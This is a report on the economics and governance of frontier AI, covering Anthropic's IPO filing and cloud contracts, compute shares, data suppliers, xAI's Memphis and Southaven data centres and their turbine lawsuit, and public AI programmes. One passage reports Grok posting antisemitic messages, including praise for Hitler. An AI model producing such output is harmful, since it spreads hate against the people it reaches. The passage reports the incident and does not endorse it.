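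More is public about Anthropic, because it had to disclose its contracts before it sold shares to the public. Amazon was projected to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Those figures come from a version of the filing that assumed a smaller share sale than the final one, so the actual percentages may differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon invested partly through loans that convert into shares and partly by buying shares directly, and that another $15 billion was still available in June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a special class of stock, held mainly by business partners, has no vote on ordinary matters. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, but they cannot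 use those shares to choose its directors.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft get their influence from their supply contracts with Anthropic. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums Anthropic owes each company whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still have to pay the remaining $20 billion of its $110 billion commitment. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Microsoft's contract, worth at least $44.9 billion, also lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

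Suppliers lend to Anthropic as well. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom, Google's partner in chip design, accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. No cash changes hands at first, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. Google can make another $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, but the targets are blacked out. Securities rules let a company withhold terms it treats as confidential and not material to investors, so the public has less information about these deals than the FTC could have demanded.

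The circular element has shrunk, at least for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, so revenue from customers could cover that spending. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the contracted revenue that Amazon's cloud business had yet to receive at the end of September. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment in the company. Anthropic would have to move its work to other chips, which would be slow even though it already uses Google's and Nvidia's as well as Amazon's. Neither company could end the relationship quickly or cheaply, so a dispute would probably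 lead to a new contract.

### How much of the world's compute they use

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI converted the figures into computing power, measured in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| End of year | Electrical capacity | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 |
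| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI was using 11% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15%, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20%. It estimates that those two, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, other companies' models and AI for images, biology or robotics.

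OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose by about a third in one year. Anthropic probably grew faster. Its quarterly compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion at the start of 2026 to more than three times that by the third quarter. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, the two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

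This calculation is not a forecast, since Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative and two years of growth make a weak trend. Once the two developers used most of the world's AI chips, their computing power could grow only as fast as the chip supply, and investment would have to more than double each year to maintain the old pace. Smaller buyers would face shortages and higher prices well before then. In an internal message in the FTC study, a cloud company employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

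### Small clouds and a late delivery

Some of the compute comes from small cloud providers called neoclouds. A typical neocloud signs a multi-year contract with a large customer, borrows against it, buys Nvidia chips, installs them in a building with a good grid connection and rents them out. CoreWeave and IREN both began as cryptocurrency miners, so they had sites and power before demand for AI took off. Their main selling point is speed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into working capacity, and later cut this to weeks, whereas a new data centre takes years.

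Microsoft rents from such firms because it cannot build fast enough for its own customers. In October 2026 it lowered its capital expenditure guidance for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to outside providers delivering capacity late. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, 2026). The delayed contracts moved to the first half of 2027, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026).

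Late deliveries by providers reduced Microsoft's spending by just under 3% of the year's budget, because finance leases count as capital expenditure only once they begin. Microsoft still wanted the capacity and expected its spending to speed up again once the providers delivered it. Small firms can evidently delay one of the richest companies in the world for a few months, but this is not leverage, because the providers did not choose to be late and wanted nothing in exchange.

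Specialist AI clouds also have far more to lose than their customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC, after the delays, that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with these firms. IREN, which has a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, earned $200 million from AI cloud services in the quarter and pushed its target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027.

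Anthropic's suppliers are similarly unequal. It has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, best known for speeding up websites. That is more than two years of Akamai's revenue but only about 1% of Anthropic's commitments. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Akamai's filings disclose the relationship, while Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

### Firms that supply training data

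Developers collect much of their training text from the public web and license some from publishers. They also need new material, such as people's rankings of several answers from a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, the developer uses these rankings to train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Producing this material takes a great deal of labour, and the FTC found that developers often give the work to specialised contractors.

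As models improved, ranking by non-experts became less useful, and suppliers began to recruit professionals. If a developer wants its model to handle company tax, for example, a supplier such as Surge AI, Mercor or Turing finds tax lawyers to write difficult cases, reference answers and detailed marking schemes. The developer uses the marking schemes to score thousands of the model's attempts and trains the model on the scores. Some frontier developers hire such experts themselves, but a developer may need tax lawyers for a month and then chemists or Korean translators. A supplier can keep these people busy by working for several developers.

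For the same reason, one supplier can usually take over from another. A developer that lost its supplier would have to recruit new experts and check their work, which might take weeks or months. Replacing TSMC would take much longer.

### Buying the small firms

Large companies can invest in a smaller firm and hire its staff without buying it outright. In June 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues to lead its new AI laboratory.

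Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, which did not want a company half owned by Meta to see what they were training their models to do. Within days, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with Scale, and other suppliers reported a surge in demand. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff. Meta had bought access to Wang and a large share of Scale, but its stake made Scale worth less to everyone else. A large company can buy a supplier fairly easily, but it may not be able to keep the trust of the supplier's other customers.

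OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. The obstacle was reportedly that Microsoft, which sold a competing tool, had a right to OpenAI's technology and might have gained a right to Windsurf's as well. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the remaining company within days.

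Both deals also made public scrutiny less likely. American merger rules generally require companies to notify the authorities before they buy voting shares or assets above a certain value. A non-voting stake, or a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers, usually does not trigger this duty. The authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then the staff have changed employers.

The claim fits specialist start-ups better than it fits the most important small firms. FTC staff found documents in which at least some companies thought a cloud partner might buy the AI developer it worked with. Yet nobody has bought OpenAI or Anthropic, and both are now too expensive for almost anyone to buy. The hyperscalers have mostly rented from small clouds instead of buying them, which leaves the small clouds with much of the debt and with chips that lose value quickly.

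### Rivals and their landlords

Start-ups still put pressure on incumbents. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, largely because businesses wanted its coding models. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. In November 2025, even Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models, promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to the investors' guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A customer who dislikes one company's prices or conduct can buy a comparable model from another.

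Much of the money still reaches the same few cloud companies. When a business replaces Google's Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, Google loses a sale, but it may rent Anthropic the chips that run Claude, and it owns part of Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023, came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which bill customers and take a fee. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

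Each view is right about a different part of the business. Competition between models is strong, in large part because of start-ups. Competition to supply compute is weaker, and each successful start-up has so far brought more business to the largest cloud providers. Using several providers gives a developer some protection. Anthropic, for example, can send new orders to whichever treats it best. But a start-up that wanted to reach the frontier today would probably need to rent compute from one of the same providers.

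DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew outside these partnerships with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it published V3, a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them without paying DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

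DeepSeek was not fully independent either. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models. Most businesses that want to run a large open-weight model also have to rent the hardware, and Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 on their clouds within about ten days of its release. But open weights make it easier to switch cloud providers, because the same model can run on any cloud with suitable chips.

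They also make it harder for a public authority to impose consequences. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after judging the company's account of its practices inadequate. The order could restrict DeepSeek's own chatbot in Italy, but not the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

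## xAI's Memphis data centre and its need for power and permits

A developer that does not want to rent from a cloud provider has to build its own data centre, which requires things that only public bodies can give, such as permits. Elon Musk's company xAI built one in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. SpaceX has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, but the lawsuits still use the name xAI.

xAI's Memphis project, Colossus, now consists of two data centres in the south of the city. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* give estimates based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

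| Date | Site | Power for computing | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus 1 | 35 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 megawatts | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 megawatts | $10.5 billion |
| November 2025 | Colossus 1 | 340 megawatts | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 megawatts | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 megawatts | $18.6 billion |
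| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | $58.0 billion |

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which made it the largest known AI data centre. Cooling and other equipment typically add another 20 to 50%. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2.

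xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at Colossus 2, but it also rents out much of its capacity. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by an energy-data firm, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

### What a data centre needs from public bodies

A developer who wants to put a data centre on American farmland usually has to ask the city or county to rezone it, which means public hearings and a vote by elected officials. xAI mostly avoided this by buying industrial property. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, Colossus 2 occupies a large warehouse, and the power plant for Colossus 2 stands on the site of an old Duke Energy plant. Converting such buildings still requires building permits, but these rarely come to a public vote. Some members of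 Memphis's city council learned of Colossus 1 only when the local chamber of commerce announced it in June 2024.

A grid connection in Memphis involves both the city and the federal government. The city owns the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. The Authority's board must approve any new load above 100 megawatts, and it approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024. Cleanview believes that Colossus 1 now has 300 megawatts of grid power. Colossus 2 needs several times as much but had no grid power in May 2026. In most of the country, the utility is a private company, and a state commission decides what it can charge.

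A company that burns gas on its own site needs an air permit. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, following plans that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. A large new source of pollution normally needs its permit before construction begins, and its owner has to install the best available pollution controls. The Shelby County Health Department handles permits in Memphis, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality handles them in Southaven, just across the state line from Colossus 2. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, which Epoch AI says was "possibly to secure faster approval".

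Water usually comes from a city utility, while state agencies regulate large wells and the discharge of wastewater. Colossus 1 uses cooling towers, which evaporate water, and Memphis takes its drinking water from an aquifer that many residents want to protect. xAI promised to build a plant, costing about $80 million, that would clean wastewater for cooling. Colossus 2 relies on air cooling, which needs more electricity but far less water, so it makes a company less dependent on the water authority.

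A data centre can run without tax relief. State legislatures can exempt servers from sales tax, and cities and counties can reduce property tax. xAI did not ask Memphis for the usual property tax reduction. Mississippi exempted the Southaven project from sales tax on its computing equipment and from corporate income tax.

### The dispute over the turbines

Utilities told xAI that power for its first group of chips would take years. The company instead began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and started up Colossus 1 in September. Cleanview contrasts those four months with waits of more than five years in Virginia. Aerial photographs later showed 35 gas turbines on the site.

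At first none of the turbines had an air permit. The county health department said it could not require one for mobile turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines for longer, and the department granted the permit that July over the objections of residents in nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, appealed on behalf of local organisations. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 that the appeal was moot, which left the permit in place. A month later the EPA ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run, as Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* notes. By then the ruling mattered less in Memphis, because xAI was removing temporary turbines there as the grid connection grew.

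It mattered a great deal in Southaven, where xAI had begun doing the same thing on a larger scale. In *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Stan (2026) reports that Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed at least 27 of them between August and December. In March 2026 the regulator granted a permit for 41 permanent generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against that permit too.

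The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. The Clean Air Act allows private parties to sue polluters, and the NAACP argued that Mississippi had no power to exempt a large source of pollution from federal law. It estimated that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. In May it asked the judge to stop the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls. According to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026), each turbine weighed 200,000 pounds and was over 100 feet long, so the NAACP thought it absurd to call them mobile. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

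Outsiders had trouble finding out how many turbines there were. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, state regulators had counted 69 by July, more than twice the number the company had previously acknowledged. Those 69 turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of the state's largest power plants. Gaffney also describes a constant drone in nearby homes, despite a $7 million sound wall, and children who could not sleep. In June residents filed a separate class action over noise and vibration.

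The federal government took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. It argued that the NAACP was threatening national security "by seeking to shut off the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation" (quoted in Mississippi Free Press, *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military was relying on Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

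Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but ruled that it could not end the suit by itself. Four days later the government filed a new claim, asking her to declare that a private suit cannot proceed over its objection. On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federally approved rules, and that the state's contrary advice did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, because citizens who sue in their own name, over harm to themselves, are not using the executive's power.

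Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law or owes a penalty. Courts consider good faith when they set penalties under the Clean Air Act, so the advice from Mississippi's regulator may still help the company at that stage.

The company has begun to replace the turbines. In July 2026 it agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), though it said this would take about a year. It had shut off 11 by the end of August. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported new generators at the site, probably the eight aircraft-derived units that the March permit covers.

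### Delay, relocation and the competition for data centres

The July agreement is a mild case of a state limiting a data centre in 2026. The first turbines had arrived in August 2025, so their one-year exemption was about to expire even under Mississippi's generous reading. The state had also approved permanent generators to replace much of their output. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by about a third between June and late November, while the lawsuit and the removals were under way. The dispute may have forced xAI to buy cleaner equipment sooner, but it has not visibly slowed the data centre.

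The penalties the NAACP wants are large for most companies and tolerable for this one. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the total would be:

69 × $124,426 ≈ $8.6 million a day

Anthropic's rent for its share of Colossus averages about $41 million a day. The total penalty could be higher if the judge finds several violations per turbine, or lower if the judge counts far fewer turbine-days than the maximum. A company that expects to pay the penalty years later may still find it worthwhile to start early. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of capacity.

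An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious. xAI has said it could not run its data centres without them, and a grid connection large enough to replace them might take years. xAI's customers could leave within 90 days. The court therefore has leverage, but fifteen months after the first turbines arrived, it had not yet decided whether they were legal.

Local governments can most freely refuse a project before construction, when the developer can also most easily go elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre campus that would have used city water. The developer kept its site outside the city limits and switched to air cooling, and by December the state had approved its agreement to buy electricity. The council was able to keep the campus off the city's water supply but not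 to stop the project.

Refusing data centres now has wider support. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters in several parts of the United States rejected data centre projects and related measures on 3 November 2026. If enough communities refuse, developers will run out of places with spare power and willing neighbours. So far they have had many sites to choose from. In the week before the vote, Musk announced progress on two more data centres in Southaven.

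States compete for data centres with tax relief. Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, gave up $928 million through its sales tax exemption in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors. In Texas, the forecast 2025 cost of a similar exemption rose from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue.

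Supporters of the exemptions argue that the data centres would otherwise go to another state. Virginia's auditors found some evidence for this in 2019, when they estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come without it. But if all the states withdrew their exemptions together, most of the data centres would probably still go somewhere in the United States, and the companies would pay more tax. The states also get few permanent jobs in return. Officials expected about 100 from the $20 billion Southaven project.

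A data centre is harder to move once it is built. xAI had spent an estimated $48.7 billion on the two Memphis sites by June 2026, and it could not take the buildings, substations and permits with it if it left. A county could in principle use this to demand more from the company once the chips are running, but it would have to threaten a large taxpayer. In xAI's case, the governor and the federal government had already asked a court to protect the project.

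### A say over noise, air and bills

Residents near Colossus have some public accountability in Bovens's sense. The lawsuit forces xAI to justify its turbines to a judge who can question its reasons, rule on them and order it to pay or stop. A federal law that lets citizens sue gave residents this accountability after their county and the neighbouring state had both accepted the company's view of the turbines. If the Justice Department wins its argument that it can end such suits, residents will lose that forum whenever the government considers the polluter important enough.

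State utility commissions provide a similar forum for electricity bills. Entergy, which operates in four southern states, had assured customers in Louisiana that Meta would cover the cost of power for its huge data centre near Monroe. At a commission hearing in October 2026, an Entergy executive admitted that other customers might have to pay part of that cost, roughly $20 billion, if Meta left early or even if it stayed for its full 20-year agreement, because some of the power plants would not yet be paid off. Entergy still expected the project to save customers $4 billion, but conceded that it could not guarantee this. xAI's private power plant spares other customers some of that risk but adds pollution near the site.

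The companies and officials do not always answer questions, even on local matters. Before Musk's announcement, Harress asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator about one of the two new data centres, and none of them confirmed the plans.

None of these bodies can ask much about the models. An air regulator considers emissions, a utility commission considers costs, and a zoning board considers land use. On 8 July 2025, six days after Shelby County issued its permit, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. The health department had no power to consider this, and a court would probably have overturned a refusal on those grounds. This limit is reasonable, since few people would want a county air official to decide what a chatbot may say.

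A city or state could still bargain for more when it sells land or grants tax relief, for example by requiring independent safety tests of any model trained on the site. This would be hard to enforce locally, because the developer could train the model elsewhere or rent the chips to another company. Anthropic already uses Colossus, so people in south Memphis live beside computers running another company's models. In the Southaven case, the judge has heard about Grok mainly because xAI and the government cited its military use as a reason to keep the turbines running.

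## What governments have paid for and what they could build

Governments paid for much of the research behind frontier AI, mostly before today's AI developers existed. People who want more public control over the technology often argue that taxpayers took the early risks and so should have a say in the result, or at least a share of the profits.

### The entrepreneurial state

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known version of this argument in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argues that governments have done much more than fund the basic science that firms neglect because competitors can copy the results, which is the usual textbook case for public research. Agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, picked promising fields, brought researchers together and paid for work that private investors considered too uncertain, and the investors came in once the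 risk had fallen. Her favourite example is the iPhone, which relies on publicly funded work on the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and voice assistants. She concludes that the public carried the risk while companies kept the rewards, and she wants governments to take part of the return through shares, royalties or loans that successful firms repay.

Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, two defenders of free markets, replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for an ingredient is not the same as creating a product. The officials who paid for satellite positioning wanted to guide weapons and ships, and had no plans for a phone. Critics also object that a list of successes leaves out the failures, and that private money might have paid for some of the same work a little later. Governments already collect a return through taxes, although Mazzucato answers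 that large technology companies are good at avoiding them.

### Ultraviolet light and neural networks

Particular cases give some idea of what private money would have done, though nobody can settle the question in general. One is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method ASML's machines use to print chips. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early images made with EUV light in 1986. Bell Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States were soon doing similar work. Livermore knew how to make the necessary mirrors because it had studied X-rays for nuclear weapons and fusion, which no chip company had reason to do.

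Federal funding for the project ended in 1996. Intel and other chip companies then paid about $250 million to keep the teams at Livermore and two other national laboratories working. ASML joined in 1999, after Washington agreed to admit a Dutch company and ASML promised to do research and buy parts in the United States. The laboratories completed a full-scale prototype in 2001. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The government paid for expertise that the market probably would not have produced, and companies paid far more to turn it into a machine reliable enough for continuous factory use.

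Public money mattered for longer in neural network research. The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network, in the 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. They thanked the Navy's research office and a private foundation for their support. Hinton moved to Canada the next year. In 2004, when most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks, the publicly supported Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave him a small programme to run.

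In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their three-person company for $44 million a few months later. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that university researchers had built with grants from the National Science Foundation and technology companies. Industry was always involved to some extent, and Bell Labs had networks reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. But companies showed little interest through most of the 2000s, and the field would probably have advanced more slowly without public grants.

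Neither history gives a government much to withhold today. The papers on backpropagation are public, so no government can withhold them now. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American agencies "march in" on patented inventions they funded and license them to other companies, but no agency has ever done so, and much of the important work on neural networks was never patented. The old research programme helps to explain why some parts of ASML's machines are American, but Washington's influence over the company comes from export rules, which would apply whoever had paid for the research.

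Governments still train many of the scientists whom AI companies hire. If a country stopped, it would hurt those companies over ten or twenty years, too slowly to affect the release of a model. Past funding supports a moral claim to some return from the companies, and perhaps, in Bovens's terms, to an account of their conduct, but a government has leverage only if it is supplying something now.

### What public programmes are building

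| Programme | Money | Computing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | 20 million francs for the wider research initiative, 2025 to 2028, plus computing time | About 6 million chip-hours | Two open models, September 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM, European Union | €37.4 million | Over 10 million chip-hours | Small reference models so far |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | Existing agency budgets and company donations | Shared supercomputers and cloud credits | Access for more than 400 research teams by August 2025 |
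| Genesis Mission, United States | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Supercomputers at the national laboratories | A shared platform for scientific AI |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | About €30 billion, public and private | Seven sites | Planned |

Apertus is the most complete public model on this list. Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre trained it, and they published the data and training methods as well as the weights. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and token:

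6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Switzerland's Apertus used roughly a third as many, two and a half years later. This computation was cheap, since 6 million chip-hours would cost $15 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour for each chip. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's open models of 2024, well behind the frontier, but it covers more than 1,000 languages. Its developers also excluded from its training data websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers.

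Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that people mainly use Apertus through a non-profit service that pools donated computing power from several countries. They support public AI, but they call the quality of the European models "still unremarkable" beside the leading open-weight families. They also think separate national projects for Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages split Europe's public computing time so that nobody had enough for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, is partly an attempt to fix this. Its grant of 10 million chip-hours is large by academic standards, but OpenAI, which had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, could use that many in six hours.

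The American programmes give researchers access to computers and rely heavily on companies. In January 2023, a task force created by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, with $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) objects that this arrangement is not truly public because it depends on contributions from the dominant companies.

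President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department is to connect the data and supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories and train models for problems such as fusion and new materials. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Within a month 24 organisations had signed up to help, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Nvidia and Oracle are working with the department to build Solstice, the largest machine announced for the laboratories. It will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, half as many as Colossus had in March 2025. The mission makes the government a better-equipped partner of the companies and was never meant to compete with them.

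Europe's gigafactories, large computing centres for training and running AI, involve the most money. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven for about €30 billion. The four largest American spenders put more than $210 billion into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the comparison is:

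- €30 billion ≈ $34.5 billion
- $210 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $2.28 billion a day
- $34.5 billion ÷ $2.28 billion ≈ 15 days

All seven gigafactories together would cost about what the four companies spend in two weeks, or what Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 alone had cost by June 2026. The plan counts on private investors to pay most of it. The EU budget covers up to 17% of the computing costs, and member states are to contribute at least as much.

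The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because the companies' money also pays for advertising systems and for cloud services to millions of customers. Training one model takes a small part of it. If the EU reserved all seven sites for a single model, it could probably train something close to the frontier, but it intends to share them among start-ups, universities and industry for many different uses.

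### The case for a public option

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States go further and have federal agencies develop models themselves, under political oversight and with public input. Small businesses and non-profits could build on these models, and Congress could tell the agencies to respect privacy or avoid unlicensed data. Schneier and Sanders considered buying or licensing models from companies, which would be cheaper, but thought this would give the public too little insight into how the models worked. They conceded that a public model might be worse and arrive later, but thought wider access justified these drawbacks.

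Supporters of public AI disagree about how much of it the government must own. Schneier and Sanders thought chips and data centres could stay private. Sitaraman and Pascal want public data centres and public cloud services too, because a government that rents them still depends on a few firms. They point to Elon Musk's control of Starlink, and to defence contractors who can miss deadlines and exceed budgets because nobody else can do the work. They argue that if the government could do some of the work itself, contractors would have to offer better terms, and officials could better judge what the contractors were selling.

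They would combine this with rules from the American tradition of regulating utilities. Governments once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could overcharge competing mines. Similarly, a cloud provider might have to give up developing models, or at least serve every developer on equal terms. Such a rule would break up Google's combination of chips, data centres and Gemini. It would also change the companies' behaviour more than a modest public model could, and cost the government much less.

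In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI industry, criticizes Sitaraman and Pascal's paper line by line. Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood answers that no such people exist in AI. Lockwood argues that AI workers can earn far more in industry and that higher government pay alone would not attract them, because they also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Lockwood adds that the government does not need to own everything, since the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have run excellent supercomputers for decades by working with contractors.

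The figures on pay support Lockwood. The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum a little below $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. But hiring is not always the obstacle Lockwood suggests. Swiss universities found enough people to train Apertus, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on salaries of up to about £145,000. A government can evidently recruit a few dozen excellent people for work they believe in, but it would struggle to recruit the thousands that a frontier developer employs, and it would also need the chips.

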